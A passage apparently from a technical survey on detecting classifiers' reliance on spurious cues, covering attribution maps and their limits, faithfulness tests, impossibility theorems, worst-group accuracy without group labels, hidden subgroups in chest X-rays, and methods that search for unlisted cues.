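Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction in *Feature salience*. They trained the same type of convolutional network on three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks.

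Networks trained on the first version used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test images but 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. Networks trained on the second version had an AUC of about 0.89 on all three kinds of test image.

The researchers then computed maps for every test image with and without a watermark, and divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio was about 1 without a watermark and about 2 with one, regardless of the network's training data. The table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained when they compared the first two kinds of network.

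| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark informative in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP (approximates Shapley values) | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε version | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ version | 67% | 3% |

Attribution to the watermark was highest in networks trained without any watermarks, so an auditor using this measure would have been most suspicious of the networks that could not have learned the cue.

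To find out what determined the maps, Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers meant dark pixels. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were essentially unchanged. But gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present than when it was absent, and integrated gradients did the same for networks trained on images with watermarks. These methods seem to respond largely to the size of the numbers that encode the image. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave the area more attribution when the watermark was present, as an edge detector would. In a second experiment, the cue was the brightness of the whole image, and the results of four of the five methods again depended more on the test image's brightness than on the network's training.

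Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience mostly drives attribution, and they question the field's best-known success, the discovery that a horse classifier relied on a copyright tag. Their experiment, which used the same LRP settings as Lapuschkin and colleagues, shows that a bright watermark in a map is not by itself evidence of reliance. It is weaker evidence against the original discovery, because Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same kind of photograph, and the maps highlighted the tag for only one. Salience alone does not explain that difference, although the two classifiers were of very different types. Editing the tag then confirmed that the horse classifier relied on it.

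The 2% to 3% comes from pooling images with and without watermarks, and the watermark's presence accounts for most of the variation in that pool, so the effect of training could be larger among watermarked images alone. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more attribution when it had been informative in training, so averages over many images contain some signal. Whether an auditor could use that signal depends on how much the average varies between networks trained in the same way, which these percentages do not show. The watermark was only a moderately strong cue, and the researchers used one architecture with default settings for every method.

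### Tests of faithfulness and their faults

Developers sometimes support a map with a *faithfulness* test, which measures whether the highlighted regions affect the output. In a deletion test, the tester removes parts of the image from highest attribution to lowest and records the model's confidence in its prediction at each step. The map scores better if confidence falls quickly, which makes the area under the confidence curve smaller. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the parts in the same order.

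The scores depend on how patches are removed from the image. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven kinds of map on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. They removed patches by filling them with black, white or the lowest intensity in the scan, or by *attention masking*, which excludes them from the transformer's computation. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for three of the seven kinds of map and for removal in random order. A lower area is better.

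| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best maps did hardly better than random order and HiResCAM did slightly worse, but all three were clearly better than random with attention masking. The black and white values lay outside the range of any scan in the test set, so the patches probably disrupted the model wherever they fell. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) had reported the same problem in insertion tests. In one example, restoring a few more pixels of an aeroplane raised the model's confidence from almost zero to almost one, which reflects the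 strangeness of half-restored images more than the importance of those pixels.

Poolpol and colleagues also found that a map's appearance was a poor guide to its faithfulness. In a malignant case, every map for the malignant class highlighted the lesion, but the methods' deletion scores differed widely. In a case without a lesion, the two best methods produced noticeably different maps. The study covers one task, 116 test scans and a classifier that was right only 57% of the time, so its ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere, but the dependence of results on the removal method is a more general concern.

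Even a sound faithfulness test answers a different question from the one an auditor asks. A faithful map of a model that uses a metal token highlights the token, and a high score would say nothing about whether that is acceptable. Clark and colleagues point out a further problem, with features that a model uses only to cancel out noise. Suppose one patch of an image has brightness b + w, where b comes from the animal and w from a watermark, and a second patch shows only the watermark, with brightness w. A good model can subtract the second from the first:

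output = (b + w) − w = b.

For b = w = 1 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assign 2 to the first patch and −1 to the second, so a third of the absolute attribution falls on a patch that contains only watermark. A deletion test would support this map, since setting the second patch to zero changes the output from 1 to 2. But the model does not rely on the watermark by the definition of reliance used here, because the watermark's effects through the two patches cancel, and adding or removing all of it leaves the output unchanged.

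Attribution methods that share a formula can share its errors, so agreement between them does not show that they measure reliance correctly. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared three attribution methods with the measured effect of changing each feature inside a small language model. For a nonlinear classifier, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28.

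### Impossibility results

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these failures are unavoidable without further assumptions. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- *Completeness*: the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline.
- *Linearity*: if the model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

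Integrated gradients and SHAP, the usual implementation of Shapley values, have both. Suppose a tester uses the attributions to decide whether a model's output is sensitive to small changes in a feature. Let sensitivity be the lowest probability, over all models that respond to the feature, that the test flags the model. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models that do not respond, that the test clears it. Then, for any class of models rich enough to include ordinary neural networks,

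specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A test that ignores the model and flags 90% of cases at random has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 10%. No test based on these attributions can guarantee a better combination.

Suppose a model's output f(t) depends only on the brightness t of a token, with t = 1 in the image and t = 0 in the baseline. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(1) − f(0), whatever values f takes in between. If f(t) = 4t(1 − t), the attribution is zero, yet dimming the token to 0.9 raises the output from 0 to 0.36. If f(t) is 2t up to t = 0.5 and 1 after that, the attribution is 1, yet changing the brightness between 0.5 and 1 does not change the output.

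Completely removing the token does change the second model's output, and the attribution of 1 equals that change. So despite the theorem, attribution is reliable here if the baseline differs from the image only in the cue, but then the tester could just run the model on that edited image. The usual baselines change the whole image at once, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, the sign of the attribution gives the wrong direction of change between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and tested whether attributions could identify the features the output was most sensitive to. Integrated gradients and SHAP did little better than chance in nearly all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local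 methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. These results do not contradict the high known-cue scores above, because the image experiments concerned single pixels and small changes in them, and a tag that covers a whole region is easier to find.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result for much simpler functions with a single group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring groups of features can succeed where scoring them individually fails, which is one reason to measure attribution over a whole token instead of pixel by pixel.

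Bilodeau and colleagues recommend asking the model directly. Suppose its output cannot change by more than L times the change in a feature, and the tester wants to detect an effect of size ε within a distance δ of the current value. Running the model at n random values in that range and raising the alarm if any output moves by more than ε gives no false alarms, and its sensitivity is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

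With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels, a sensitivity of 90% is estimated to take about 20,000 runs. Testing one well-chosen edit takes much less computation, but it covers only that edit.

### Maps made to mislead

Adebayo and colleagues, Clark and colleagues, and Poolpol and colleagues all cite research showing that attribution maps can also be manipulated deliberately. Changes to an image that people cannot see can alter its map, and a developer can modify a model so that its maps show no sign of reliance on a spurious feature while its predictions stay much the same. An auditor with reason to distrust the developer should therefore compute the maps independently, on images the developer has not seen, and should still test the model's outputs even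 if the maps look clean.

### Where maps do well

Attribution maps are more useful for choosing what to test than for deciding whether a model relies on it. Researchers used them to find the copyright tag, the padding around aeroplanes and the side markers on COVID-19 X-rays, and in each case an edit then supported the suspicion that the model relied on the feature. A false alarm at this stage wastes only the time needed to test one more edit.

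Attribution checks also do better when the tester compares models instead of judging one map by eye. Li, Bai and colleagues pasted objects onto scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. They then counted how often the scene network's map gave a region more attribution with an irrelevant object there than without it. Random maps would do so half the time. For one type of network, plain gradients did so in 0.5% of images, Grad-CAM in 9% and integrated gradients in 11%. This is an easier test than the watermark test, because the object hides scenery that the network could have used, but it shows that false alarms are not inevitable. The researchers warn that the ranking of methods changed with the data set and even with the training settings.

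Some later studies vary the strength of the cue and check whether the attributions change with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) trained networks to recognise dogs, ships and cars, with a small patch as a cue for dogs. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the most highlighted pixels in pictures of patched ships fell inside it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tests concept attributions by raising the share of images with an artificial shortcut from 0% to 100% and checking whether the attribution to real concepts falls along with accuracy on clean images. A check that tracks reliance across such a range is more trustworthy than one that has only separated extreme cases.

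Other studies combine attribution maps with interventions. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) uses attribution to choose suspicious regions, then masks them in the image or suppresses them inside the network. It uses the resulting change in performance, rather than the map, as evidence that the model relies on those regions.

### Finding a cue and finding none

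If a map highlights a token, a tester can edit that token to check whether the model relies on it, but a set of clean maps doesn't identify anything specific to test. The model may still use a cue that the test images lack, a cue such as blur that has no clear location, or a cue that the reviewer mistakes for part of the core feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed found a similar imbalance in text. When they added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, attribution identified the affected features with an AUC of 0.79. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the AUC was 0.52, about chance, although the language model's output had shifted in the expected direction in 77% of cases.

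A clean result is stronger evidence when the check is more likely to detect reliance. In an invented example, 40% of comparable models rely on a cue, and the check wrongly flags 20% of the models that don't. If the check catches reliance on a visible token 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability of reliance from 40% to 8%. If the cue could be anything and the check catches only half of such cases, a clean result lowers the probability only to 29%. A flag in this case raises it to about 63%, and the tester can then edit the highlighted feature to see whether the model relies on it. The tester can measure the detection rate for the visible token with positive controls, but not for cues that nobody has thought of, because no positive controls exist for them.

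## Evaluating a model when group labels are missing

Most data sets don't record the spurious cue. A tester may suspect that an X-ray model relies on pacemakers, but if the archive doesn't list which patients have one, the tester can't sort the images into groups. The tester can still calculate a lower bound on the worst group's accuracy, guess the groups, or pay someone to label part of the data.

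### What the overall error rate guarantees

Let e be the model's error rate on the whole test set and a the share of the test set that belongs to some group. Errors in the group are part of all errors, so a times the group's error rate cannot exceed e:

error rate in the group ≤ e / a.

If a model's overall error rate is e, its error rate on any group that makes up at least a share p of the data is at most e/p, even if nobody has thought of that group. With an overall error rate of 2%, a group that makes up 10% of the data has an error rate of at most 20%. For a group that makes up 1%, the formula gives 200%, which is no limit, because the model could be wrong about every member of the group and those mistakes would be only half of its errors. The tester should use the upper end of a confidence interval for e.

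Class labels tighten the bound, because each group lies within one class. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land are 1.2% of all images but 5% of the waterbird images. A 2% error rate on waterbirds therefore means an error rate of at most 40% on waterbirds on land, while a 2% overall error rate gives no limit. The choice of test images can tighten the bound further, without background labels. If a tester photographs birds at an inland site where at least half the waterbirds are on land, a 2% error rate on waterbirds means an error rate of at most 4% on those on land.

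Some training methods apply the same idea by minimising the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss of the fraction α of examples with the highest loss. No group of at least that size can have a higher average loss. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, minimising CVaR gave a worst-group accuracy of 75.9% on Waterbirds, against 72.6% for ordinary training. The guarantee covers every possible subset of at least that size, and the hardest subset need not resemble any real group. Waterbirds on land made up only 1% to 10% of the hardest subset during training.

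### Four ways to guess the groups

*Just Train Twice* treats a first model's mistakes as a rough substitute for the minority groups, in which the cue suggests the wrong label:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop early.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a new network on data in which each of these examples appears many times, for instance 50.

On Waterbirds, the first network misclassified 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but these made up only 19.1% of its mistakes. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that about 27% were landbirds on water and 53% were waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the right label. The network probably missed so many waterbirds because they are the rarer class. This mixture does no harm in training, and worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7% when the researchers removed the waterbirds on water from the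 set of mistakes. But a tester who measured a model's accuracy on the mixture would learn little about how it performs on waterbirds on land.

*Environment inference* (EIIL) searches for a split of the data in which the first model is underconfident on one part and overconfident on the other. It multiplies the model's scores by a factor w, initially 1, and looks for the split that makes the loss within a part change fastest as w changes (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023, *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*).

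Suppose a model looks only at the background, which indicates the correct label 95% of the time, and assigns that label log-odds of 2.94. Over the whole data set, the slope of the loss at w = 1 is zero, because log-odds of 2.94 match the background's 95% accuracy. The slope is −0.15 where the background is right, since more confidence would reduce the loss, and 2.80 where it is wrong. Splitting the data by whether background and label agree therefore gives both parts steeper slopes than the whole data set, and the search can find this split without information about backgrounds. Group DRO then uses the two parts as its groups.

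*GEORGE*, a method from 2020, clusters the features that an ordinarily trained network computes, and runs group DRO on the clusters.

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) builds the guessed groups into the classifier with a *routing tree*. After a short first round of training, the tree splits each class into an "easy" branch of correctly classified images and a "hard" branch of misclassified ones. Each branch gets its own output, training continues, and the branches may split again. For a new image, the output with the highest score gives both the class and the branch, so the tree can sort test images into groups without labels.

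Garg and colleagues calculate how well the first round's mistakes should isolate the minority groups. If the cue matches the label in a share ρ of the examples, and the first model departs from the cue in a share ε, the minority share of the mistakes is

(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)].

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, the minority groups' share of the error set is 72%. This share is very sensitive to ε, falling to 32% at ε = 0.10. In Liu and colleagues' error set for Waterbirds, the two minority groups together made up about 46%.

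On the Waterbirds test set, the tree put 82% of landbirds with water backgrounds and 74% of waterbirds with land backgrounds in the hard branch of the correct class. On CelebA, it put 73% of blond men in the hard "blond" branch and 74% of blond women in the easy one. But because blond women are far more common in the test set, the hard branch would contain about 132 blond men and up to 640 blond women, so men could make up as little as 17% of the blond people in it.

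### Training on guessed groups and on true ones

Garg and colleagues compare worst-group accuracy across methods, mostly using figures from the original publications. ExMap, by Chakraborty and colleagues, clusters attribution maps.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 63.3% | 40.3% |
| GEORGE | None | 76.2% | 53.7% |
| Routing tree | None | 88.0% | 86.1% |
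| ExMap | None | 92.5% | 84.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Environment inference | Validation | 87.3% | 81.3% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation | 92.1% | 86.9% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The best methods without group labels come within about three points of group DRO on CelebA and seem to match it on Waterbirds. CelebA is the better test because the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so any method that tunes or retrains on it benefits from someone's earlier knowledge of the groups. Differences of a few points between publications also mean little, since published figures for environment inference on Waterbirds range from 77.2% to 87.3%.

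Joshi and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, using the same tuning procedure for every method. Networks had to recognise four kinds of scene, and 98.5% of the training images of each kind contained an inserted object that served as the cue. In one version, the object for each kind of scene was always of the same type, such as a golf ball in recreational scenes, and networks learned the cue quickly. In the other, the object in recreational scenes could be a golf ball, a basketball or a tennis ball, and networks took longer to learn the cue. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

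| Method | Source of the groups | Fast cue | Slow cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 21.9% | 29.3% |
| Just Train Twice | First model's mistakes | 63.5% | 55.8% |
| SPARE | Clusters of early outputs | 66.3% | 62.2% |
| Environment inference | Search for a split | 64.4% | 65.9% |
| SSA | Predictor trained on labelled validation data | 66.0% | 68.7% |
| Group balancing | True labels | 64.4% | 69.9% |
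| Group DRO | True labels | 64.7% | 65.5% |

With the fast cue, guessed groups worked about as well as true ones. With the slow cue, Just Train Twice scored 14 points below group balancing and SPARE scored 8 points below, while environment inference was less affected. An early model that has only half learned the cue also uses some core features, so its mistakes no longer identify the images with a misleading cue. A tester should therefore trust guessed groups more for a crude cue such as a tag than for one that varies from image to image.

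### Dilution

Even when guessed groups are good enough for training, they distort measured accuracy in the same way as wrong cue labels do. Suppose a model is right about 60% of the true minority group and 98% of everything else, and that 40% of the guessed group belongs to the minority. The measured accuracy is

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 98% = 82.8%.

Measuring accuracy on the guessed group understates the 38-point gap by more than half. If only 19.1% of the guessed group belonged to the minority, as with the mistakes on Waterbirds, measured accuracy would be 90.7%, and the model would appear to meet a 90% minimum.

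If the tester knows the minority share p and the accuracy r on the rest, the calculation can run backwards:

minority accuracy = (measured accuracy − (1 − p) × r) / p.

To estimate p, someone has to label a sample. If 20 of 50 labelled images belong to the minority, the confidence interval for p runs from 28% to 54%, and the corrected accuracy could be between 43% and 70%. Even this wide range would be enough to reject the model.

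The correction also assumes that the images in the guessed group are typical of their true groups, which is unlikely when a first model's mistakes define the group. Blurred, half-hidden and mislabelled images end up there whatever their background. If the model is right about only 85% of the majority images in the guessed group, measured accuracy falls to 75%, and part of that shortfall is unrelated to the cue. If the group consists entirely of the audited model's own mistakes, accuracy is zero by definition. Dilution therefore makes the minority's accuracy look too high, while selection by difficulty makes it look too low, and without labels the tester cannot tell which effect is larger.

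### Choosing a model without group labels

Without group labels, a developer has to treat each class as a single group and choose settings and stopping points by worst-class accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that this lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and by 5.0 points on CelebA. Blond men are only 6% of the blond people in CelebA's validation set, so a model that correctly classified 95% of the blond women and 40% of the blond men would still have 92% accuracy on the blond class.

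Missing group labels can lower worst-group accuracy much more when a method has more settings to choose. With no group labels in training or validation, Yang and colleagues measured worst-group accuracies of 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA for Just Train Twice, compared with 69.1% and 57.6% for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues, who introduced Just Train Twice, had already reported that choosing its settings by average accuracy lowered its worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA.

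Many methods that researchers describe as working without group labels train without them but still use them to choose settings. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) lists four, including Just Train Twice and environment inference. Across the data sets that Joshi and colleagues tested, the worst settings within the recommended ranges gave at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy of the best ones. A developer who claims to have used no group labels should say how they chose the settings.

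Tuning takes few group labels. Just Train Twice still reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.9% on Waterbirds when Liu and colleagues tuned it on 119 labelled images, and 82.2% on CelebA with 993. A random sample of 993 images from CelebA's validation set would include about nine images of blond men. Nine images can be enough to choose between good and bad settings, but are far too few to show that the chosen model meets a required minimum accuracy on that group.

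Ghaznavi and colleagues' own method, EVaLS, does without group labels entirely. It starts from an ordinarily trained network and divides held-out data into two parts:

1. In one part, take the k examples of each class with the highest loss and the k with the lowest.
2. Retrain the last layer on these examples, which should contain a more even mix of minority and majority groups.
3. In the other part, use environment inference to split each class in two.
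4. Choose k and the other settings by the lowest accuracy in any of these environments.

The environments do not have to match the true groups. If minority examples make up shares p₁ and p₂ of two environments, and the model's accuracy is m on the minority and r on the rest, its accuracies on the two environments differ by (p₁ − p₂)(m − r). On the data sets with spurious cues, the shares differed by 28.7 points on average. With accuracies of 60% and 98%, the environments would differ by 11 points, which is easily large enough to guide the choice of settings. In the smaller class of CivilComments, however, the shares differed by only 0.8 points, so the same accuracies would produce a difference of 0.3 points. Ghaznavi and colleagues treat that data set as out of scope.

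Where EVaLS applies, choosing settings without group labels gave nearly the same worst-group accuracy as choosing them with true group labels. Accuracy without the labels was 88.4% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 82.1% on UrbanCars, compared with 89.4%, 84.6% and 83.5% with them.

Labels for the wrong cue can be worse than no labels. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two cues in the lower half, a colour and a type of picture (digit or clothing), and gave the training methods labels only for the type. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, last-layer retraining did far worse with these labels than with labels for both cues. EVaLS without labels did better than a version that used the type labels to choose its settings.

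The routing tree method compares settings by the lowest validation accuracy among the tree's branches. During training, this figure had a rank correlation with true worst-group accuracy of 0.92 on CelebA and 0.87 on Waterbirds, but only 0.43 on a set of handwritten digits whose rare group was easy to learn. But the figure is not an estimate of worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, it averaged 70.2% on validation data, while true worst-group accuracy was 86.1% on the test set. Each branch belongs to one predicted class, so its accuracy is the precision of those predictions, which tends to be low for a rare class such as blond hair.

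### The price of labels

Labelling a suspected cue often takes less time than working around missing labels. A group needs 35 test examples before it can pass a 90% floor. To find that many, the tester has to label a random sample of about 350 images if the group makes up 10% of the data, or 3,500 if it makes up 1%. At five seconds per image, 3,500 labels take about five hours. Garg and colleagues' run of Just Train Twice on Waterbirds took 567 minutes on one processor. At five seconds per image, a person could have labelled the background of every training image in 400 minutes. Labels cost much more when only a radiologist can recognise the cue.

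The tester can label fewer examples by starting with a guessed minority group. If 19% of that group actually belongs to the minority, finding 35 minority examples takes about 185 labels. But such a sample over-represents difficult images, so it is better evidence that a model fails than that it passes.

In an invented example, a test set of 10,000 images has 100 in the minority group, and a guessed group of 200 images contains 80 of those 100. The tester labels the 200 images and finds that the model is right about 48 of the 80. Depending on how many of the other 20 it gets right, its accuracy on the minority group is between 48% and 68%, which is below a 90% floor. If the model had been right about all 80, its accuracy could still be as low as 80%. To find even five of the remaining 20, the tester would have to label about a quarter of the other 9,800 images. The tester also needs a random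 sample of those images to estimate how many minority images the guessed group missed.

A third option is to label a small sample, train a program on it to recognise the cue, and use the program to label the rest. SSA does this for training data. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, SSA reached 89.4% on CelebA, the same as group DRO with true labels, and with the slow cue it did better than every method that guessed the groups. If the program's labels are used for testing, they need the same checks as human labels.

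### Hidden subgroups in chest X-rays

Clinical data are harder to handle because even detailed patient records may omit attributes that affect the model's predictions. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested whether clustering can find subgroups that the records don't identify. They trained a network to detect an enlarged heart on a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed records. They then clustered the validation images into 15 subgroups, using the network's predictions and features from CLIP, a general-purpose image model. Finally, they assigned each of the 22,281 test images to one of these subgroups.

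Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered subgroups, compared with about 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as age, sex, race and type of X-ray. Part of this wider range comes from the method itself, because the clustering uses the network's own predictions. In the subgroup with the lowest accuracy, the network diagnosed an enlarged heart in almost everyone, and 61% of the patients had one. The 61% accuracy therefore mostly reflects how often a confident positive prediction was right, and is not evidence of a spurious feature.

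In one of three checks on the subgroups, the researchers used two artificial cues, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines. Each cue appeared in 80% of the positive training images and 20% of the negative ones. Without any information about the cues, the clustering separated all four combinations of the two cues with only mild mixing. It also revealed accuracy gaps that a tester who knew only about the lines would have missed. This is good evidence that the method can find strong, visible cues, but it does not show how well the method finds weak ones.

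For the real X-rays, they compared the records of patients in each subgroup with those of everyone else. The subgroups differed most clearly in how the X-ray was taken, such as from the front or the side, and less in demographics. The result depended on the features used for clustering. Four subgroups were associated with lung diseases when the features came from a model trained on biomedical images, but none were when they came from CLIP. Both sets of features produced a subgroup with many pacemakers and low accuracy (76% and 73%).

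Finally, Bissoto and colleagues checked whether the pacemaker subgroup could substitute for missing pacemaker labels. They retrained the network with group DRO, using membership in that subgroup as the group label. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative cases) on X-rays with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This improvement is encouraging but uncertain, because only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations and the standard error of a 70% accuracy on 200 images is also 3.2 points.

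The network's results on several subgroups remained unexplained. Two subgroups had similar records, including many tubes and other support devices, but the share of enlarged hearts that the network detected differed by 24 percentage points. Explaining such a difference means searching for a cue that nobody has recorded, but a hospital can act before finding it. For example, the network detected only about 10% of the enlarged hearts in a subgroup made up largely of men with a high body mass index, and a hospital could send those patients' X-rays to a radiologist.

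## Searching for cues nobody has listed

The tests described so far start from a suspected cue, or at least from examples on which the model does badly. A developer who wants to make a broader claim has to search for cues nobody has suspected. Search methods can find such cues, but data alone can't show which of the features they find are spurious.

### Why data alone cannot identify a spurious feature

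Suppose features A and B each match the label in 90% of examples, and their mismatches are independent. Both match in 81% of the examples, only A in 9%, only B in 9%, and neither in 1%. These figures stay the same if A and B trade places, so the data don't show which one is the core feature. A good model should follow the core feature when the two disagree. Alavi gives a short proof that, for any classifier, accuracy on the examples where only the spurious feature is wrong if A is the core feature and the same accuracy if B is the core feature add up to 100%. At least one of them is therefore 50% or lower.

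Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove a general version for data pooled from several environments, such as hospitals. They call a feature stable if it directly causes the label. They show that any such data could have come from a different process that produces exactly the same inputs and labels, but in which a feature that was spurious in the original process is stable.

Two sets of coloured handwritten digits illustrate the problem. In both training sets, the digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time and its colour matches 85% of the time. In one set the shape is stable and the colour is spurious, and in the other the roles are reversed. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The table shows test accuracy.

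| Method | Given the environments | Shape stable | Colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures (extra weight on a first model's mistakes) | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

No method did well on both sets without being told which environment each example came from. Environment inference treats whatever a first model relies on as spurious. The first model relied on colour in both sets, so the method succeeded on the set where colour was spurious and failed on the other.

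Invariant risk minimisation looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every environment. It worked on both sets because comparing the environments reveals which cue is stable. In the set where shape is stable, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training environments, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. In the set where colour is stable, the rate for colour is constant and the rate for shape varies. The method only helps if the spurious cue's connection with the label differs between environments. Chest tubes accompany treated collapsed lungs at most hospitals, so comparing hospitals might not expose them as a spurious cue.

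A tester can also check whether a cue is spurious by experiment, such as putting the same bird on a new background and asking an ornithologist whether the label has changed. Often no experiment is needed, because people already know that a gull in a forest is still a waterbird. The search methods below all depend on this kind of knowledge, which comes either from people or from a language model.

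### Sorting images by what a network responds to

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, had people make the judgement for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet:

1. Take a network trained on images altered to fool it. The neurons of such networks tend to respond to patterns that people can recognise.
2. For each class, pick the five neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute most to the class score.
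3. Show people the images that activate each neuron most, with heat maps and with versions that exaggerate the pattern. Ask whether the pattern is core or spurious for that class.
4. Give every image in the class a *spuriosity* score, which is the average standardised activation of the neurons marked as spurious.
5. Compare a model's accuracy on the images with the highest and lowest scores.

People judged 5,000 class-neuron pairs and marked 630 of them, across 357 classes, as spurious. A neuron that responds to flowers, for example, is core for daisies but spurious for monarch butterflies. All 89 models tested did worse on images that scored low for the spurious cue, such as otters away from water. The accuracy gaps were largest in much the same classes across models, which suggests that the training data matter more than the training method.

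The search also works on small data sets, where it needs only a new last layer on the same network. On Waterbirds it found neurons that respond to the background. On CelebA it found neurons that respond to faces instead of hair, and the images that activated them most and least seemed to differ by race. Skin colour may therefore be a second cue for hair colour. The benchmark's four groups would not reveal this cue because they are defined by hair colour and gender.

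But the search covers only five neurons per class, all from one network. A class with no spurious neuron among its top five may have one ranked sixth, and the model under audit may use a cue that this network does not respond to. The accuracy gap is also measured on different images, and otters on land may be harder to recognise for other reasons. In some classes the gap was reversed, often because high-scoring images were mislabelled or contained several objects. A large gap therefore identifies a cue worth editing, but does not show that the model relies on it.

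### Language models that propose cues

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images, are harder to search because testers usually can't see their training data, let alone divide it into groups. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) requires only test images labeled with the objects they contain. For each object, such as a fire hydrant, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 things that often appear with it, such as a road. An object detector ranks the hydrant images by how clearly they show a road. The tester takes the 50 or 100 images at each end of the ranking, asks the model whether each one contains a hydrant, and compares its accuracy on the two sets. The same procedure on images without hydrants measures how often a road makes the model report a hydrant that is not there.

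On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini recognised 88.0% of objects when the strongest cue was present and 67.6% when it was absent. For Qwen3.5, a model from 2026, the figures were 96.9% and 86.4%. Qwen3.5 also reported objects that were not there in 6.8% of images with the cue and 0.3% of images without it. In tests of three models on another data set, naming the strongest cue in the prompt widened the recognition gap between images with and without the cue for two models, from 6.2 to 8.1 points and from 6.2 to 6.9, and narrowed it for the third, from 10.4 to 9.6.

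These gaps are probably overestimates, because SpurLens reports the largest gap among the candidates for each object. Suppose a model is 90% accurate whatever else is in the image, and the tester compares 100 images at each end for 32 unrelated candidates. The largest gap would still average about 9 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found evidence of real effects, but to estimate the size of an effect, a tester should measure it again on new images.

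SpurLens also prioritises precision over completeness. It discards candidates that would be hard for the detector to find, such as "sunlight", so it can't reveal a model's reliance on lighting.

For text, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, combine the proposal of cues with a test of whether the model uses them:

1. Show a language model training examples without their labels, and ask for surface patterns that recur but are not logically necessary for the task. It writes each pattern as an executable rule that is true or false for any text.
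2. Run the rules on the training data and keep those associated with a label. Repeat the statistical test on data held out from the first test, and select up to ten rules.
3. Check whether the model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but that label is wrong.
4. Have a language model edit the pattern out of a sample of texts. The rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model, the validator, checks that the correct label still holds.
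5. Confirm the cue if the edits significantly lower the model's probability for the associated label.

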